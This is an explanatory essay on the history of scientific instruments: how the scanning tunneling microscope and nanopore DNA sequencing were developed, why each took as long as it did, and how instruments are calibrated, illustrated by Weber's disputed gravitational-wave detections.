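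Better film would have helped little in the 1970s because the images contained so little fine detail to record. Replacing film made a great difference only after microscopes, samples and software had improved.

Crystallography was similarly limited by both phases and computers. Perutz could have found some phases in 1943 if he had tried mercury then instead of in 1953. He could have used them for a flat projection, which needs few spots, but Kendrew found that projections of such a complicated molecule revealed almost nothing because its parts overlapped. A 2 Å map would still have had to wait for the computers of the late 1950s. A fast computer in 1943 would not have been enough either, because there were no phases for it to use.

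One improvement can also address two limits. Direct detectors reduced noise, but much of their benefit came from tracking the sample's movement, which film could not do.

The safest check is to measure each component separately against a known answer. Engineers can test a detector with an electron beam and no protein. Microscopists can compare a sample's diffraction pattern with its image, since movement blurs the image but hardly affects the pattern. Glaeser and Hall describe another test, in which paraffin crystals on a thick carbon film gave images with the full contrast that theory predicts at about 4 Å. This showed that movement could be overcome for at least some samples, before anyone had managed it with a protein in ice. If no separate test is possible and improving single components has achieved nothing, it is worth improving two together before ruling either out.

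## A small team and a few years: the scanning tunneling microscope

The scanning tunneling microscope (STM) can show single atoms on a surface. Like crystallography and cryo-EM, it had several limiting components, but four people at an IBM laboratory near Zurich dealt with all of them in less than four years.

### How a current can show atoms

The STM has no lens. A sharp metal tip sits a few ångströms above the surface, with a small voltage between the two. By the rules of classical physics, electrons don't have enough energy to cross the gap. In quantum mechanics each one has a small chance of appearing on the other side, which physicists call tunneling. The resulting current *I* falls off exponentially with the width of the gap, *d*:

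I ∝ exp(−2κd), where κ = √(2mφ) / ħ

Here *m* is the mass of an electron, *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *φ* is the work function, the energy an electron needs to escape the metal. A work function of 4 electronvolts (eV) gives a *κ* of about 1.02 per ångström (Å). Moving the tip 1 Å closer therefore multiplies the current by exp(2.05), or roughly eight. In their Nobel lecture, *Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, Binnig and Rohrer (1986) use the round figure of ten, which fits a work function of about 5 eV.

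The current changes so steeply with distance that a 2 percent change in it corresponds to a movement of only a hundredth of an ångström. The steepness also lets a rough tip work like a very sharp one. One atom usually sticks out furthest, and an atom 2.5 Å further back carries less than 1 percent as much current, so nearly all the electrons pass through the front atom.

To make an image, the tip sweeps across the surface in parallel lines while a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant. The recorded heights form a relief map of the surface. The map follows the electrons rather than the atomic nuclei, so a bump isn't always an atom.

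### Twenty-seven months to the first current

Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented the scanning tunneling microscope (STM) while working on another problem at IBM. The company was trying to make a fast computer from superconducting switches, each with an insulating film about a nanometre (10 Å) thick, and tiny holes in the films ruined the switches. Rohrer hired Binnig, who was just finishing his doctorate, to find a way of examining the films, according to Mody (2004) in *Crafting the Tools of Knowledge*, a history of the STM and its relatives. In autumn 1978 they thought of tunneling from a tip to one small spot at a time, and a couple of weeks later they realised that moving the tip would also give them a picture. They applied for a Swiss patent on 22 December, according to Granek and Hon in *Searching for Asses, Finding a Kingdom*, long before they had anything that worked.

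Vibration was the worst problem, since an ordinary building shakes by far more than a few ångströms. With the technicians Christoph Gerber and Edi Weibel, they first built an instrument that would float above a superconductor, in a very high vacuum and close to absolute zero. Building and testing it took a year, and it was so complicated that they never used it. Its replacement was made with a lot of Scotch tape and had a glass laboratory jar as its vacuum chamber. It still floated, on magnets above a superconducting lead bowl, and used about 20 litres of liquid helium an hour. The team measured at night to avoid vibrations. Later they hung an STM from a rubber band as a quick trial, found that it worked, and changed to metal springs.

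They moved the tip with piezoelectric ceramic, which stretches or shrinks slightly under a voltage. The ceramic could position the tip to a fraction of an ångström, but its range was only a few thousandths of a millimetre. To bring the sample within reach, the team built what they called the louse, a small plate on three metal feet. A voltage clamped some of the feet while the plate stretched or shrank, so it could walk in steps as small as 100 Å.

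On the night of 16 March 1981, the current fell exponentially as the team widened the gap. This did not prove that the electrons were crossing a vacuum, because they can also tunnel through a layer of dirt. The work function, calculated from the steepness of the fall, was barely 1 eV instead of the expected 4 or 5. The team then measured the ceramic and found that it moved only half as far as its manufacturers stated, so the true distances were half as large and the fall was twice as steep. Because the work function is proportional to the square of the steepness, the corrected value was about four times as high, just over 4 eV.

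The tip's shape was the hardest thing to control. In the patent, Binnig and Rohrer had expected the current to spread over a spot about 50 Å in radius. Once they understood that a single protruding point carried most of the current, they tried to sharpen that point by touching the surface gently or applying a strong electric field. They repeated this until the images improved, but recalled that "sometimes it worked, other times it did not."

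The project needed no extra staff or funding. Othmar Marti, who worked in the laboratory as a student, told Mody that Binnig probably spent 60 to 70 percent of his time on it and Rohrer about 10 percent. Even if both technicians worked on nothing else, the first 27 months took only about five person-years.

### From steps to atoms

Three months after the first tunneling result, the team had images of steps one atom high on a crystal of calcium, iridium and tin. They had spent part of that time waiting for power supplies. In 1982 they resolved rows of atoms on gold, but few surface scientists were interested, because other methods had already largely established how those atoms were arranged.

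Silicon was a much better subject. The atoms on one kind of silicon surface rearrange into a pattern called 7×7, whose repeating unit is seven times as long and seven times as wide as that of the crystal below. Electron diffraction had revealed the pattern in 1959, but not where the atoms were, and theorists had been proposing rival models ever since.

The first attempts to image the pattern on silicon failed because the surface was disordered. Franz Himpsel, a visiting IBM surface scientist, then advised the team not to clean the silicon by bombarding it with ions. They followed his advice in autumn 1982, and it worked immediately. Each unit of the pattern had 12 bumps, with a deep hole at each corner. A chart recorder had drawn the STM's scan lines on paper, so Gerber cut them out and assembled them into a three-dimensional model.

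The image ruled out every model then in print, although one came close. The STM showed only the top layer of atoms, although Granek and Hon say it solved the puzzle. The model scientists now accept came from electron diffraction in 1985, and in it the atoms below the top layer are rearranged too. Binnig and Rohrer shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in physics with Ruska, the inventor of the electron microscope.

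### The Topografiner

Russell Young had built most of the same instrument a decade earlier at the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His Topografiner also used piezoelectric ceramics to scan a sharp tip over a surface, with a feedback circuit to control its height. But the tip stayed much further from the surface, and a higher voltage pulled electrons out of it. NIST's *The Topografiner* gives its resolution as 30 Å in height but only 4,000 Å sideways, no better than a light microscope's.

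Young also brought the tip close enough for tunneling and measured the current, but he couldn't make images at that distance because the feedback became unstable. Each ångström closer makes the current about eight times as sensitive to movement, so a circuit adjusted for one distance overreacts at a smaller one. The remedy is an amplifier whose output is the logarithm of the current, which, according to the formula, changes by the same amount for each ångström at any distance. Young had diagnosed the fault, and in July 1971 his plans included a better circuit, but the Bureau's managers ended the project that month.

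Young had little to work with, according to Mody. His vacuum chamber was an old naval gun barrel, which apparently amplified sound like a drum, and he relied almost entirely on one technician, Fredric Scire. Congress was pressing the Bureau to do more for industry, and the managers thought the instrument was expensive and could do little that others couldn't. They promoted Young to run a new division. Other scientists took the project's cancellation as a bad sign. A physicist at Ford told Mody he had assumed that if the Bureau could get no further with all its resources, he certainly couldn't.

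### When it could first have worked

Young's measurements show that by 1971 the tip, the ceramics and the vacuum were good enough for tunneling. Logarithmic amplifiers and springs already existed, and the paper model of silicon shows that the STM didn't need a computer. Mody says that the Topografiner's basic components had been available for decades, but this is weaker evidence, because the history of the telescope shows that a list of parts is an unreliable guide to when an instrument could have been built.

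NIST thinks the improved circuit alone might have let Young make images by tunneling. Seeing atoms would probably have taken longer, because even his steadiest readings varied by about 3 Å, the height of a layer of atoms. The STM was therefore feasible in about 1973 at the earliest, eight or nine years before one worked.

Money explains part of that delay. The other part is that nobody expected to see atoms. Young thought the sideways resolution could not be much finer than the radius of the tip, and hoped for 200 Å at best. A short calculation would have given a more encouraging answer. Suppose the end of the tip is a smooth ball of radius *R*. At a sideways distance *x* from its lowest point, the gap is wider by about *x*²/2*R*, so the current falls to 37 percent of its peak where

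x = √(R / κ)

For a tip with a radius of 1,000 Å, the resolution is only about 31 Å. Binnig and Rohrer think that if Young's group had combined tunneling with scanning, "even if only in their minds", and estimated the resolution, it would probably have arrived at the STM.

The Zurich team learned of Young's paper only shortly before getting its first images. Reading it earlier might have saved them some work. Binnig also later admitted that physicists looking for gravitational waves already knew many of his team's tricks for stopping vibration. But Mody argues that not knowing about earlier failures helped the team keep going. Like Khorana's report on copying DNA, the record of the Topografiner contained both a good idea and a reason to give up on it.

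### Copies and descendants

The silicon paper came out in January 1983 and brought many visitors to Zurich, but no other laboratory resolved atoms for two years. Binnig and Rohrer heard rumours that scientists were betting cases of champagne that the images were computer simulations. When people from nine leading groups met in a hotel room in Cancún late in 1984, only the Zurich group had succeeded. Several others did so over the next few months. At Bell Labs in New Jersey, Jene Golovchenko had needed about $100,000 for a vacuum system and other equipment. Mody found that knowing how to prepare silicon helped groups at least as much as visiting Zurich did.

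The instrument soon became simpler. Gerber built a pocket-sized STM whose tip and sample were so firmly connected that they shook together, so a stack of metal plates separated by rubber was enough to protect it from vibration. Paul Hansma's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that tunneling also worked in air. Without a vacuum chamber to open and pump out again, they could alter a microscope in minutes instead of weeks.

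In *Vacuum Tunneling* (1986), Calvin Quate of Stanford recalls that he was looking for a new direction when he learned about vacuum tunneling on a flight to London in April 1982. Binnig and Gerber spent 1985 in California, partly in Quate's laboratory. An STM works only on samples that conduct electricity, but Binnig also wanted to study samples that don't. The three built the atomic force microscope, in which the tip is on a small flexible strip. Forces from the atoms in the sample bend the strip, and in the first version an STM measured the bending. Later versions bounce a laser beam off the strip instead. Biologists could now use a probe microscope on proteins and cells in water.

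Other probe microscopes measure magnetism, electrical capacitance or light close to a surface. By 1986 a Stanford student, Doug Smith, was selling STM kits for about $5,000 each, and companies founded in California soon offered complete instruments. NIST reports that by about 2000 scientists were publishing nearly 5,000 papers a year on probe microscopy.

### What made it fast

The Zurich team could buy most of the parts or make them in a workshop, so they never had to wait long for a better version. The direct detectors for cryo-EM took about a decade, partly because each new design had to be made in a chip factory.

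A trial usually took hours or days. If the tip hit the surface, the team reshaped it and tried again that night. The engineers of the James Webb Space Telescope could not work this way, because they could not test the whole telescope in space before its launch in 2021 and nobody can go out to repair it.

The same few people designed the STM, built it, used it and interpreted the images, so whoever saw a bad image could change the instrument the next morning. They depended on colleagues for crystals and advice about surfaces, but those colleagues worked nearby in the same large industrial laboratory. LIGO, by contrast, needed about a thousand scientists, and a change to one part of a detector could affect the work of many others.

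Finally, the silicon image persuaded many experts immediately. Don Hamann, a theorist at Bell Labs who reviewed the paper, had paid little attention to the gold results but started work on the theory of the STM at once. The spacing of the pattern matched what diffraction had shown, and random noise was unlikely to produce the same 12 bumps repeatedly. The bets show that this did not convince everyone. Small groups could also build Weber's gravitational-wave bars, but these were much less convincing because their output was a slight disturbance in a noisy signal, which physicists could argue about for years. Nanopore sequencing, which took 25 years from sketch to product, lacked several of these advantages.

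Young had most of them but lacked a striking image, and he also needed more time. His project lasted about two years from first funding to cancellation. The Zurich team took 27 months just to demonstrate tunneling, and for part of that time Rohrer kept the work out of senior managers' sight.

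## Twenty-five years from sketch to product: nanopore DNA sequencing

Nanopore sequencing reads a strand of DNA by pulling it through a hole little more than a nanometre wide and measuring how the strand changes an electric current. The biochemist David Deamer sketched the idea in June 1989, and a device based on it reached its first outside users in 2014. The basic idea was right, but developing it into that device took about six times as long as getting the STM to show the atoms on silicon.

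### Reading DNA before nanopores

Sanger's 1977 method makes many copies of a piece of DNA and stops each one at a random point by mixing a few altered bases in with the ordinary ones. Nothing can attach to an altered base, so the copy ends there. An electric field then sorts the copies by length. If the copies that are one, two, three and four bases long end in G, A, T and C, the sequence begins GATC.

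At first, biologists labelled the copies with radioactivity and read the results by eye, a few hundred bases at a time. This was enough for single genes and small viruses. In 1986 a group at the California Institute of Technology replaced the radioactive labels with four coloured dyes that a laser could detect, and automatic machines went on sale the next year. With these and later models, biologists sequenced the first bacterium in 1995 and published a draft of the human genome in 2001.

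454 Life Sciences released the first short-read machine in 2005. The British firm Solexa, which Illumina soon bought, followed in 2006. Solexa's machine fixes millions of DNA fragments to a glass surface and copies each one into a small cluster. It adds a coloured base to every cluster, photographs them all at once, and repeats both steps. The early machines read only about 35 bases of each fragment, compared with up to 1,000 for Sanger's method, but they read millions of fragments at the same time.

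The US National Human Genome Research Institute has estimated what a human genome cost at large sequencing centres:

| Date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million |
| Mid-2007 | $9 million |
| Early 2012 | $7,700 |
| Late 2015 | $1,250 |
| 2022 | $525 |

The cost of sequencing fell about tenfold in the six years before 2007, and then more than a thousandfold in under five years as the centres changed to short-read machines. Manufacturers now quote much lower prices. In 2022 Illumina announced a machine meant to sequence a genome for about $200, and in 2025 Ultima Genomics quoted $80. These prices cover the chemicals for a machine running at full capacity, and leave out most of the labour and interpretation.

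Cheap short reads let researchers compare thousands of people's genomes and look for the mutations in a tumour, and let doctors check a fetus for extra chromosomes using DNA from the mother's blood. But short reads can't show how the long repetitive parts of a genome fit together. If the same sequence repeats for 10,000 bases, a 100-base fragment from the middle could belong almost anywhere in it. Machines that read much longer pieces, made chiefly by Pacific Biosciences (PacBio) and Oxford Nanopore, solve this problem. Most genetics research therefore didn't depend on nanopores, though some did.

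### A sketch and a toxin

In 1989 Deamer was studying how the first cells might have formed and trying to get the building blocks of DNA through an artificial membrane. On a drive through Oregon, he thought that a large enough pore might let a whole strand through.

A membrane with one pore separates two salt solutions. A voltage across the membrane drives ions through the pore, producing a steady current. DNA is negatively charged, so the same voltage pulls a strand into the pore, where it leaves less room for the ions and the current drops. The four bases have different shapes, and Deamer expected each to reduce the current by a different amount.

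He left the idea in his notebook until 1991, when he discussed it with the Harvard biologist Daniel Branton. They needed a pore wide enough for a strand of DNA. According to *Three decades of nanopore sequencing* (Deamer, Akeson and Branton, 2016), a 1986 paper had suggested that α-hemolysin, a protein that staphylococcus bacteria use to punch holes in cells, might be wide enough. John Kasianowicz of NIST was already working with α-hemolysin. He and Sergey Bezrukov of the National Institutes of Health had found conditions that kept the pore from closing by itself. Such closures would have looked just like a molecule blocking the pore.

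Late in 1993, Deamer and Kasianowicz added RNA to one side of a membrane containing a single pore. The current immediately began to dip for about a millisecond at a time. When they reversed the voltage, the dips stopped. In further experiments, longer RNA gave longer dips, and the dips disappeared as an enzyme chopped up the RNA.

This still did not prove that the molecules went all the way through. The pore looked too narrow for double-stranded DNA, so Branton's group prepared a mixture of single and double strands. Kasianowicz counted the dips while Branton's group used PCR to count the molecules that reached the far side. Only single strands had crossed, and the two counts matched. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper, according to the trade publication GEN, and it came out in another journal in 1996.

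### Too fast to read

The strands went through the pore at up to a million bases a second. Nobody could read them at that speed, as a short calculation shows.

Take a current *I* of 100 picoamperes (pA), or 10⁻¹⁰ amperes, and a base that spends a time *t* of one microsecond in the pore. If *e* is the charge on a single ion, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, the number of charges that pass is

n = It / e ≈ 600

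The ions arrive at random, so the count varies by about √600, or 25, even when the base is the same. If the currents for two kinds of base differ by 1 pA, their counts differ by only about 6. The bases are easier to tell apart if each stays longer, because the difference in counts grows in proportion to the time, while the random variation grows as the square root of the time.

| Time per base | Charges that pass | Random variation | Difference made by 1 pA |
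|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 600 | 25 | 6 |
| 100 microseconds | 60,000 | 250 | 600 |
| 1 millisecond | 600,000 | 800 | 6,000 |

At a millisecond the difference is about eight times the random variation, which is enough to tell the bases apart. DNA in the pore lowers the current and therefore the variation, but at 15 pA and one microsecond the variation is still about 10 charges. Amplifiers also add noise. Deamer and colleagues put the minimum at more than 100 microseconds per base, while Branton, Deamer and colleagues called for at least a millisecond in *The potential and challenges of nanopore sequencing* (2008). Lowering the voltage could not slow the strand enough, because even the lowest voltage that moved it pushed each base through in 10 microseconds or less.

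An early result made the problem look easier than it was. In the late 1990s Mark Akeson, who had joined Deamer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made RNA strands with 30 adenines at one end and 70 cytosines at the other. The current showed two clear levels because the two parts coil differently. The cytosine part forms a helix thin enough to pass through the pore intact, while the adenine part forms a wider one that has to unwind first. In DNA, the differences in current turned out to be 5 percent or less.

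### A pore with a short constriction

Even a stationary strand would have been hard to read with α-hemolysin. The narrow part of its channel is 5 nanometres long, and the bases in a stretched strand are about 0.4 nanometres apart, so 10 to 15 of them affect the current at once. Twelve bases have 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences, and no amplifier could distinguish that many current levels within a range of 100 picoamperes.

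The inventors' first patent had suggested looking for a pore with a shorter sensing region. A candidate appeared in 2004, when crystallographers published the structure of MspA, a protein from a bacterium's outer membrane. It is shaped like a funnel, and its narrowest part is about as wide as α-hemolysin's but at most 0.6 nanometres long. Jens Gundlach, a physicist at the University of Washington, predicted that MspA would distinguish bases better than α-hemolysin did.

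The natural protein did not let DNA through. Gundlach's group replaced the negatively charged amino acids in the channel's lining with neutral or positive ones, and reported in 2008 that single strands now passed. By 2010 the group had shown that the altered pore could distinguish all four bases, with larger differences in current between them than α-hemolysin gave.

Hagan Bayley, a chemist at Oxford, modified α-hemolysin instead. His group and Reza Ghadiri's had shown in 2005 that a single adenine among cytosines changed the current, and by 2009 Bayley's group could distinguish all four bases. Both groups held the DNA still by attaching something too bulky to enter the pore, which let them test the pore before anyone could control how fast the strand moved through it.

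The sensing region could be shorter than theory predicted. Branton and colleagues argued in 2008 that even an infinitely thin hole would sense about 3 nanometres of DNA, because the electric field spreads on both sides. Simulations of MspA later gave about 1.2 nanometres. Up to five bases still affected the current at once, but five bases have only 1,024 possible sequences.

### An enzyme that holds on

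The patent also proposed using an enzyme to control the strand. A polymerase is too large to enter the pore, so it can sit on top and release the strand one base at a time. The inventors applied for the patent, *Characterization of Individual Polymer Molecules Based on Monomer-Interface Interactions* (Church, Deamer and colleagues, 1998), in March 1995 and received it in August 1998.

The voltage pulled the DNA out of the enzyme's grip. In experiments published in 2007, the Klenow fragment, the enzyme Cetus first used for PCR, slowed the strand greatly but did not move it step by step. Ghadiri's group then alternated the voltage, letting the enzyme add a base and then pulling the DNA back to check the result. By 2010 nobody had followed more than two base additions in a row with enzymes of this family.

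That year Akeson's group reported that the polymerase of a virus called phi29 stayed on the pore more than 10,000 times as long as Klenow. When a short piece of DNA kept the enzyme from starting too early, a single pore could process up to 500 strands one after another. On most strands, the enzyme stepped through 25 bases, first in one direction and then in the other.

Biochemists already knew that the phi29 enzyme held on to DNA unusually firmly. In 1989, the year of Deamer's sketch, Margarita Salas's group in Madrid had reported that it could copy more than 70,000 bases without letting go. That didn't guarantee that it would hold on against a voltage, but it was a good reason to try it early. As with Taq polymerase and PCR, the enzyme the inventors needed was already in the literature, in this case for about twenty years.

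In October 2011 Max Cherf took the enzyme from Santa Cruz to Gundlach's laboratory in Seattle, where he and Elizabeth Manrao combined it with MspA. They used a strand in which the bases C, A and T repeated, and the current rose and fell in a matching pattern. Oxford Nanopore, which Bayley had helped found in 2005, says it first combined a modified pore with an enzyme in the summer of 2010 and obtained its first sequence in March 2011.

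### Decoding overlapping signals

About five bases affect each current level, so software has to work out the sequence from overlapping groups of bases. Suppose the pore contains CATCA. After one step, the first C has left and a new base has entered, so the pore must contain ATCAA, ATCAC, ATCAG or ATCAT. A single noisy level might fit fifty of the 1,024 possible five-base groups, but very few of those also fit the levels before and after it.

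There are far too many possible sequences to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, published in 1967 for decoding radio messages, avoids checking them all by keeping only the most probable route to each of the 1,024 groups at every step, then extending those routes by one base. At the end of the strand, it chooses the most probable route and traces it back.

Two kinds of error are hard to remove this way. The enzyme waits for a random time before each step, and if it moves on too quickly, the software can miss a base. If the same base occurs many times in a row, the current stays at one level, and the software has to estimate the number of repeats from how long that level lasts.

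When the first users received their devices in June 2014, a single read at Santa Cruz matched the known sequence at 66 percent of bases. Five months later, with new chemistry and software, the figure was 85 percent. Reading both strands of the same molecule raised it to 92 or 93 percent. Oxford Nanopore later switched to neural networks and newer pores, and reported 98.3 percent in 2020 and more than 99 percent in 2021.

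Combining many reads of the same DNA removes random errors. One group assembled the whole genome of *E. coli* from nanopore data alone with 99.4 percent accuracy, which left nearly 28,000 errors in 4.6 million bases.

### What had to wait for what

Separate laboratories improved the pore and the enzyme at the same time, without having to wait for each other. Bayley could test pores on stationary DNA, and Akeson could test enzymes on α-hemolysin, even though that pore blurred the bases together. More people could also have tested more proteins at once.

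The decoding had to wait for a working pore and enzyme. Programmers could try the method, which had existed since 1967, on simulated data, but they needed the pore and enzyme to measure which current went with each group of bases. They had to repeat these measurements for each new pore.

Oxford Nanopore could develop the electronics independently of the biology, and it built chips with 4, 9 and then 128 sensors while the chemistry was still unfinished. But a full trial of the product required all the parts together, and outside users couldn't discover what went wrong in their own laboratories until then.

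### From a trace to a product

Oxford Nanopore first planned to use an enzyme to cut bases off the end of the DNA, so that each one would fall into the pore separately. This method, which Illumina funded, would have avoided the overlapping signals, but it wasn't working. Hamers reports in *Making the MinION* that the company dropped it for whole-strand reading after seeing the results from Santa Cruz with enzymes such as phi29. Illumina then claimed rights to the new approach, and the lawsuits nearly crippled Oxford Nanopore.

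In February 2012 the company announced the MinION, a sequencer small enough to hold in one hand, but it took two more years to release it. The company had to invent a tougher membrane, because a fragile one made of fats would not have survived the post. Flaws in the microchip's design also caused delays, according to GEN.

Hamers puts the total investment up to the release at $200 million. Early users paid a $1,000 deposit and received a device weighing about 100 grams. It had 2,048 pores, of which the software monitored 512. The early users helped find the device's faults, and anyone could buy one from May 2015.

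Useful results followed within a year. In April 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Joshua Quick of the University of Birmingham carried a sequencing laboratory to Guinea in suitcases. UC Santa Cruz reports that the team sequenced the virus from 142 patients and had results within 24 hours of collecting a sample. Until then, new virus genomes from the epidemic could take months to become public.

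Nanopores also helped to fill the repetitive gaps in the human genome. In 2018 a team at Nottingham read a single piece of DNA 2.3 million bases long. The first gapless human genome was published in 2022, and Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Following the central dogma*, call the role of nanopores in it irreplaceable. That project also relied on long, very accurate reads from PacBio's machines.

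Protein pores still read fewer than 1,000 bases a second each, and according to the newsletter *Notes on Nanopores*, they probably can't go much faster because the current is so small. Roche announced a different solution in 2025. Its method first converts the DNA into a molecule about 50 times as long, so that the code for each base is far enough from its neighbours to read clearly. Branton and colleagues described a similar scheme in 2008 that converted each base into 24 bases.

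### The dispute over credit

The history by Deamer, Akeson and Branton begins with Deamer's notebook and with ideas that Church and Bayley had at about the same time. In a 2016 letter to the journal that published it, Kasianowicz and Bezrukov argued that the history gave too little credit to earlier research on how polymers (chain molecules) enter and move through single channels.

They have a good case on the experiments. Bezrukov and two colleagues published a paper in 1994 on counting polymer molecules as they moved through an ion channel, and the inventors' history does not cite it. Deamer chose α-hemolysin partly because he had heard Kasianowicz speak about it, and the first tests took place in Kasianowicz's laboratory with a pore he knew how to keep open. The history does mention this help. Kasianowicz was also first author of the 1996 paper and one of the five inventors on the patent.

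The idea of reading a sequence appears in Deamer's dated sketch, which shows individual bases changing the current. The polymers in the earlier work had no sequence to read. In 2006 the American Physical Society (APS) called Kasianowicz one of the first to suggest nanopore sequencing, but Deamer could still have thought of it before they met. It seems fair to credit Deamer and Church with the proposal, and Kasianowicz and Bezrukov with much of the knowledge that made it possible to test. Dating the project only from the sketch leaves out some of the work it needed.

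### Why it took so long

The simple version of the idea could not work because the strand moved about a thousand times too fast and the sensing region was much too long. The inventors understood both problems by about 2000, and solving them required no new physics.

The search for suitable proteins took much longer. Nobody could calculate whether an enzyme would hold on to DNA against the voltage, or whether DNA would enter an altered pore, so each candidate needed an experiment. The experiments were slow. Science Notes (2002) describes a student at Santa Cruz spreading a membrane with a brush made of a single sable hair, then waiting an hour to a day for one pore to form.

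A lack of money slowed the search. The work began on a small grant, and few laboratories took part until the US genome institute started a programme in 2003 and 2004 to cut the cost of sequencing a genome to $1,000. It eventually gave out more than $50 million across several methods. The single-base test, the new pore and the phi29 result all followed within about six years. Money doesn't explain all of this progress, because the structure of MspA came out at almost the same time as the first grants.

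Scepticism probably did less harm than the inventors' stories suggest. One critic compared the idea to cold fusion, and two leading journals rejected the first paper. But the doubts were reasonable, and Branton himself said in 2002 that there was "no guarantee it's going to work". Jeffery Schloss of the genome institute asked that year whether it would ever work, and then ran the programme that paid for much of the research. Many of the researchers predicted in 2002 that a product would be on sale within ten years, and they were wrong by only two or three years.

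A working laboratory version might have been possible soon after 2000. By then biochemists had the phi29 enzyme, the structure of α-hemolysin and methods for altering it, and Bayley later showed that an altered α-hemolysin can distinguish the bases. Its signal would have been harder to decode than MspA's, so 2004 is a safer estimate of the earliest feasible date. The first sequence came in 2011, so a better search and earlier funding might have saved about seven years. They would have saved much less of the time Oxford Nanopore spent on membranes, chips and early users' complaints.

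## Calibrating and copying an instrument

Oxford Nanopore's first outside users could easily check their sequencers by running DNA of known sequence and counting the errors. The builders of some instruments have no such sample and may need years to show that the readings are right. Other laboratories also have to get copies working, which is often much harder than the published description suggests.

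### Known samples, second methods and false signals

The simplest way to calibrate an instrument is to use it on something people have already measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), originally by the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, gives the example of a new spectrometer. Physicists know the wavelengths of hydrogen's light very precisely, so the builder can check the spectrometer's readings against them.

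Three of these wavelengths are 656.3, 486.1 and 434.0 nanometres. Suppose the spectrometer reads the first two as 660.3 and 488.1. The true values are 170.2 apart and the readings are 172.2 apart, so the scale is about 1.2 percent too long. The builder can correct for that and use the third wavelength to test the correction. If the error is even along the scale, the uncorrected reading should be 435.4. A reading of 437 would mean the error is uneven and the builder needs more known wavelengths.

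Known samples test an instrument only over the range they cover, and people usually build a new instrument to go beyond that range. An independent method can help check the results there. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists see the same dense dots in cells through several kinds of microscope, which work so differently that they are unlikely to all produce the same false dots. But two methods can share a fault. From the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes saw folds in the membranes of many kinds of bacteria and named them mesosomes. The folds came from the chemicals with which nearly everyone preserved the cells.

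Builders can also feed in a fake signal to see whether the instrument detects it. The sociologist Harry Collins recounts that LIGO physicists twice analysed fake gravitational waves that colleagues had secretly put into the detectors (*Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, 2018). Testing a blank sample shows whether the instrument detects things that aren't there.

An instrument needs calibrating for as long as it runs, because its parts drift. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, describes how physicists at the Large Hadron Collider constantly recalibrate its detectors. The detectors' electronics filter out nearly all the collisions, which can number up to 30 million a second, so the physicists also keep a small random sample chosen without the filters, in case the filters are biased.

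### Weber's gravitational waves

Joseph Weber could not calibrate his aluminium bars against a known gravitational wave, because nobody had ever measured one. The bars also vibrated slightly from their own heat. To separate waves from this noise, Weber used two detectors far apart and looked for moments when the readings from both jumped at once.

Some of these coincidences happen by chance. Suppose each detector jumps 1,000 times a day at random, and two jumps within half a second of each other count as a coincidence. Each jump in the first detector then coincides with any jump in the second that falls within a one-second window around it. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the expected number of chance coincidences is 1,000 × 1,000 / 86,400, or about 12 a day. Over nine days that makes 104, give or take about 10, and Weber would need roughly 30 more to have a strong case. He could measure the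 chance rate by shifting one record in time and counting again, since signals from real waves would line up only when the shift was zero.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Weber reported more coincidences at zero shift than chance would produce. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) reports that the rate was about a thousand times what Einstein's theory implied, and that the events at first seemed to peak every 24 hours, when the detectors faced the centre of the galaxy. This wrongly gave the claim some credibility. Gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so they would have produced a peak every 12 hours. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

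Six other experiments found nothing. The groups exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's work. They also put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but not when they analysed the output by Weber's preferred method. Weber could not detect such pulses with that method either.

The critics also tried Weber's method on their own data and still found nothing. Weber had conceded that their method was better at finding the short pulses most physicists expected. In 1976 he concluded that the real waves must be longer, but Ronald Drever had already searched for longer pulses without success. Weber had also suggested that energy stored in a bar might amplify a weak wave. Drever's group fed pulses too small to detect into its bar for two months, and none became detectable.

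Weber's own analysis had serious problems. He admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Critics suspected him of adjusting the threshold for counting a jump until he got the best result, and two of them showed by computer simulation that this could produce a signal from noise. Weber denied it, and in 1976 he published results for a range of thresholds, all of which showed some excess coincidences. Hardly any physicists paid attention, because they had agreed by about 1975 that his claim was unfounded. He defended it until he died in 2000.

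### The experimenters' regress

Collins studied the dispute as it happened. He interviewed eight scientists in Britain and America in 1972 and 14 more in 1975 and 1976 (Collins, 2016, *The book, the author, the community and expertise*). He had planned to trace how working detectors spread from one laboratory to another, as he was already doing for a new kind of laser. He could tell that a laser worked if it made the laboratory wall smoke. But while driving across Nevada, he realised he couldn't tell whether anyone had a working gravitational-wave detector, because that was what the scientists were arguing about (Physics Today, *Q&A*, 2021).

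Harry Collins described a problem he called the experimenters' regress. To find out whether gravitational waves of a given strength exist, physicists need a good detector. But to find out whether a detector is good, they have to see whether it gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether the waves exist. Physicists who disagree about the waves can therefore dismiss each other's experiments as badly done, and repeating the experiments doesn't settle the matter.

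Calibration pulses may not settle a dispute over an instrument, because a critic can object that they differ from the real signal. Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept electrical pulses as a substitute for gravitational waves. Some physicists built rotating dumbbells whose gravity tugged on a detector bar, but Weber could have rejected those too, since the ordinary pull of a nearby mass is not a wave. In Collins's account, the argument ended because certain scientists worked to build agreement on which experiments were competent. The other groups' negative results were open to interpretation until Richard Garwin flatly rejected Weber's claim in print, which Collins thinks encouraged others to do the same.

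Franklin replies that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors, checked one another's data and tried his method, while Weber had made mistakes that he could not explain away. Franklin grants that no formal rule sets how many mistakes are too many, but he argues that a judgement can be reasonable without one. Collins denies having called the critics irrational, so the two are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. They still disagree about whether the evidence was enough to end the dispute.

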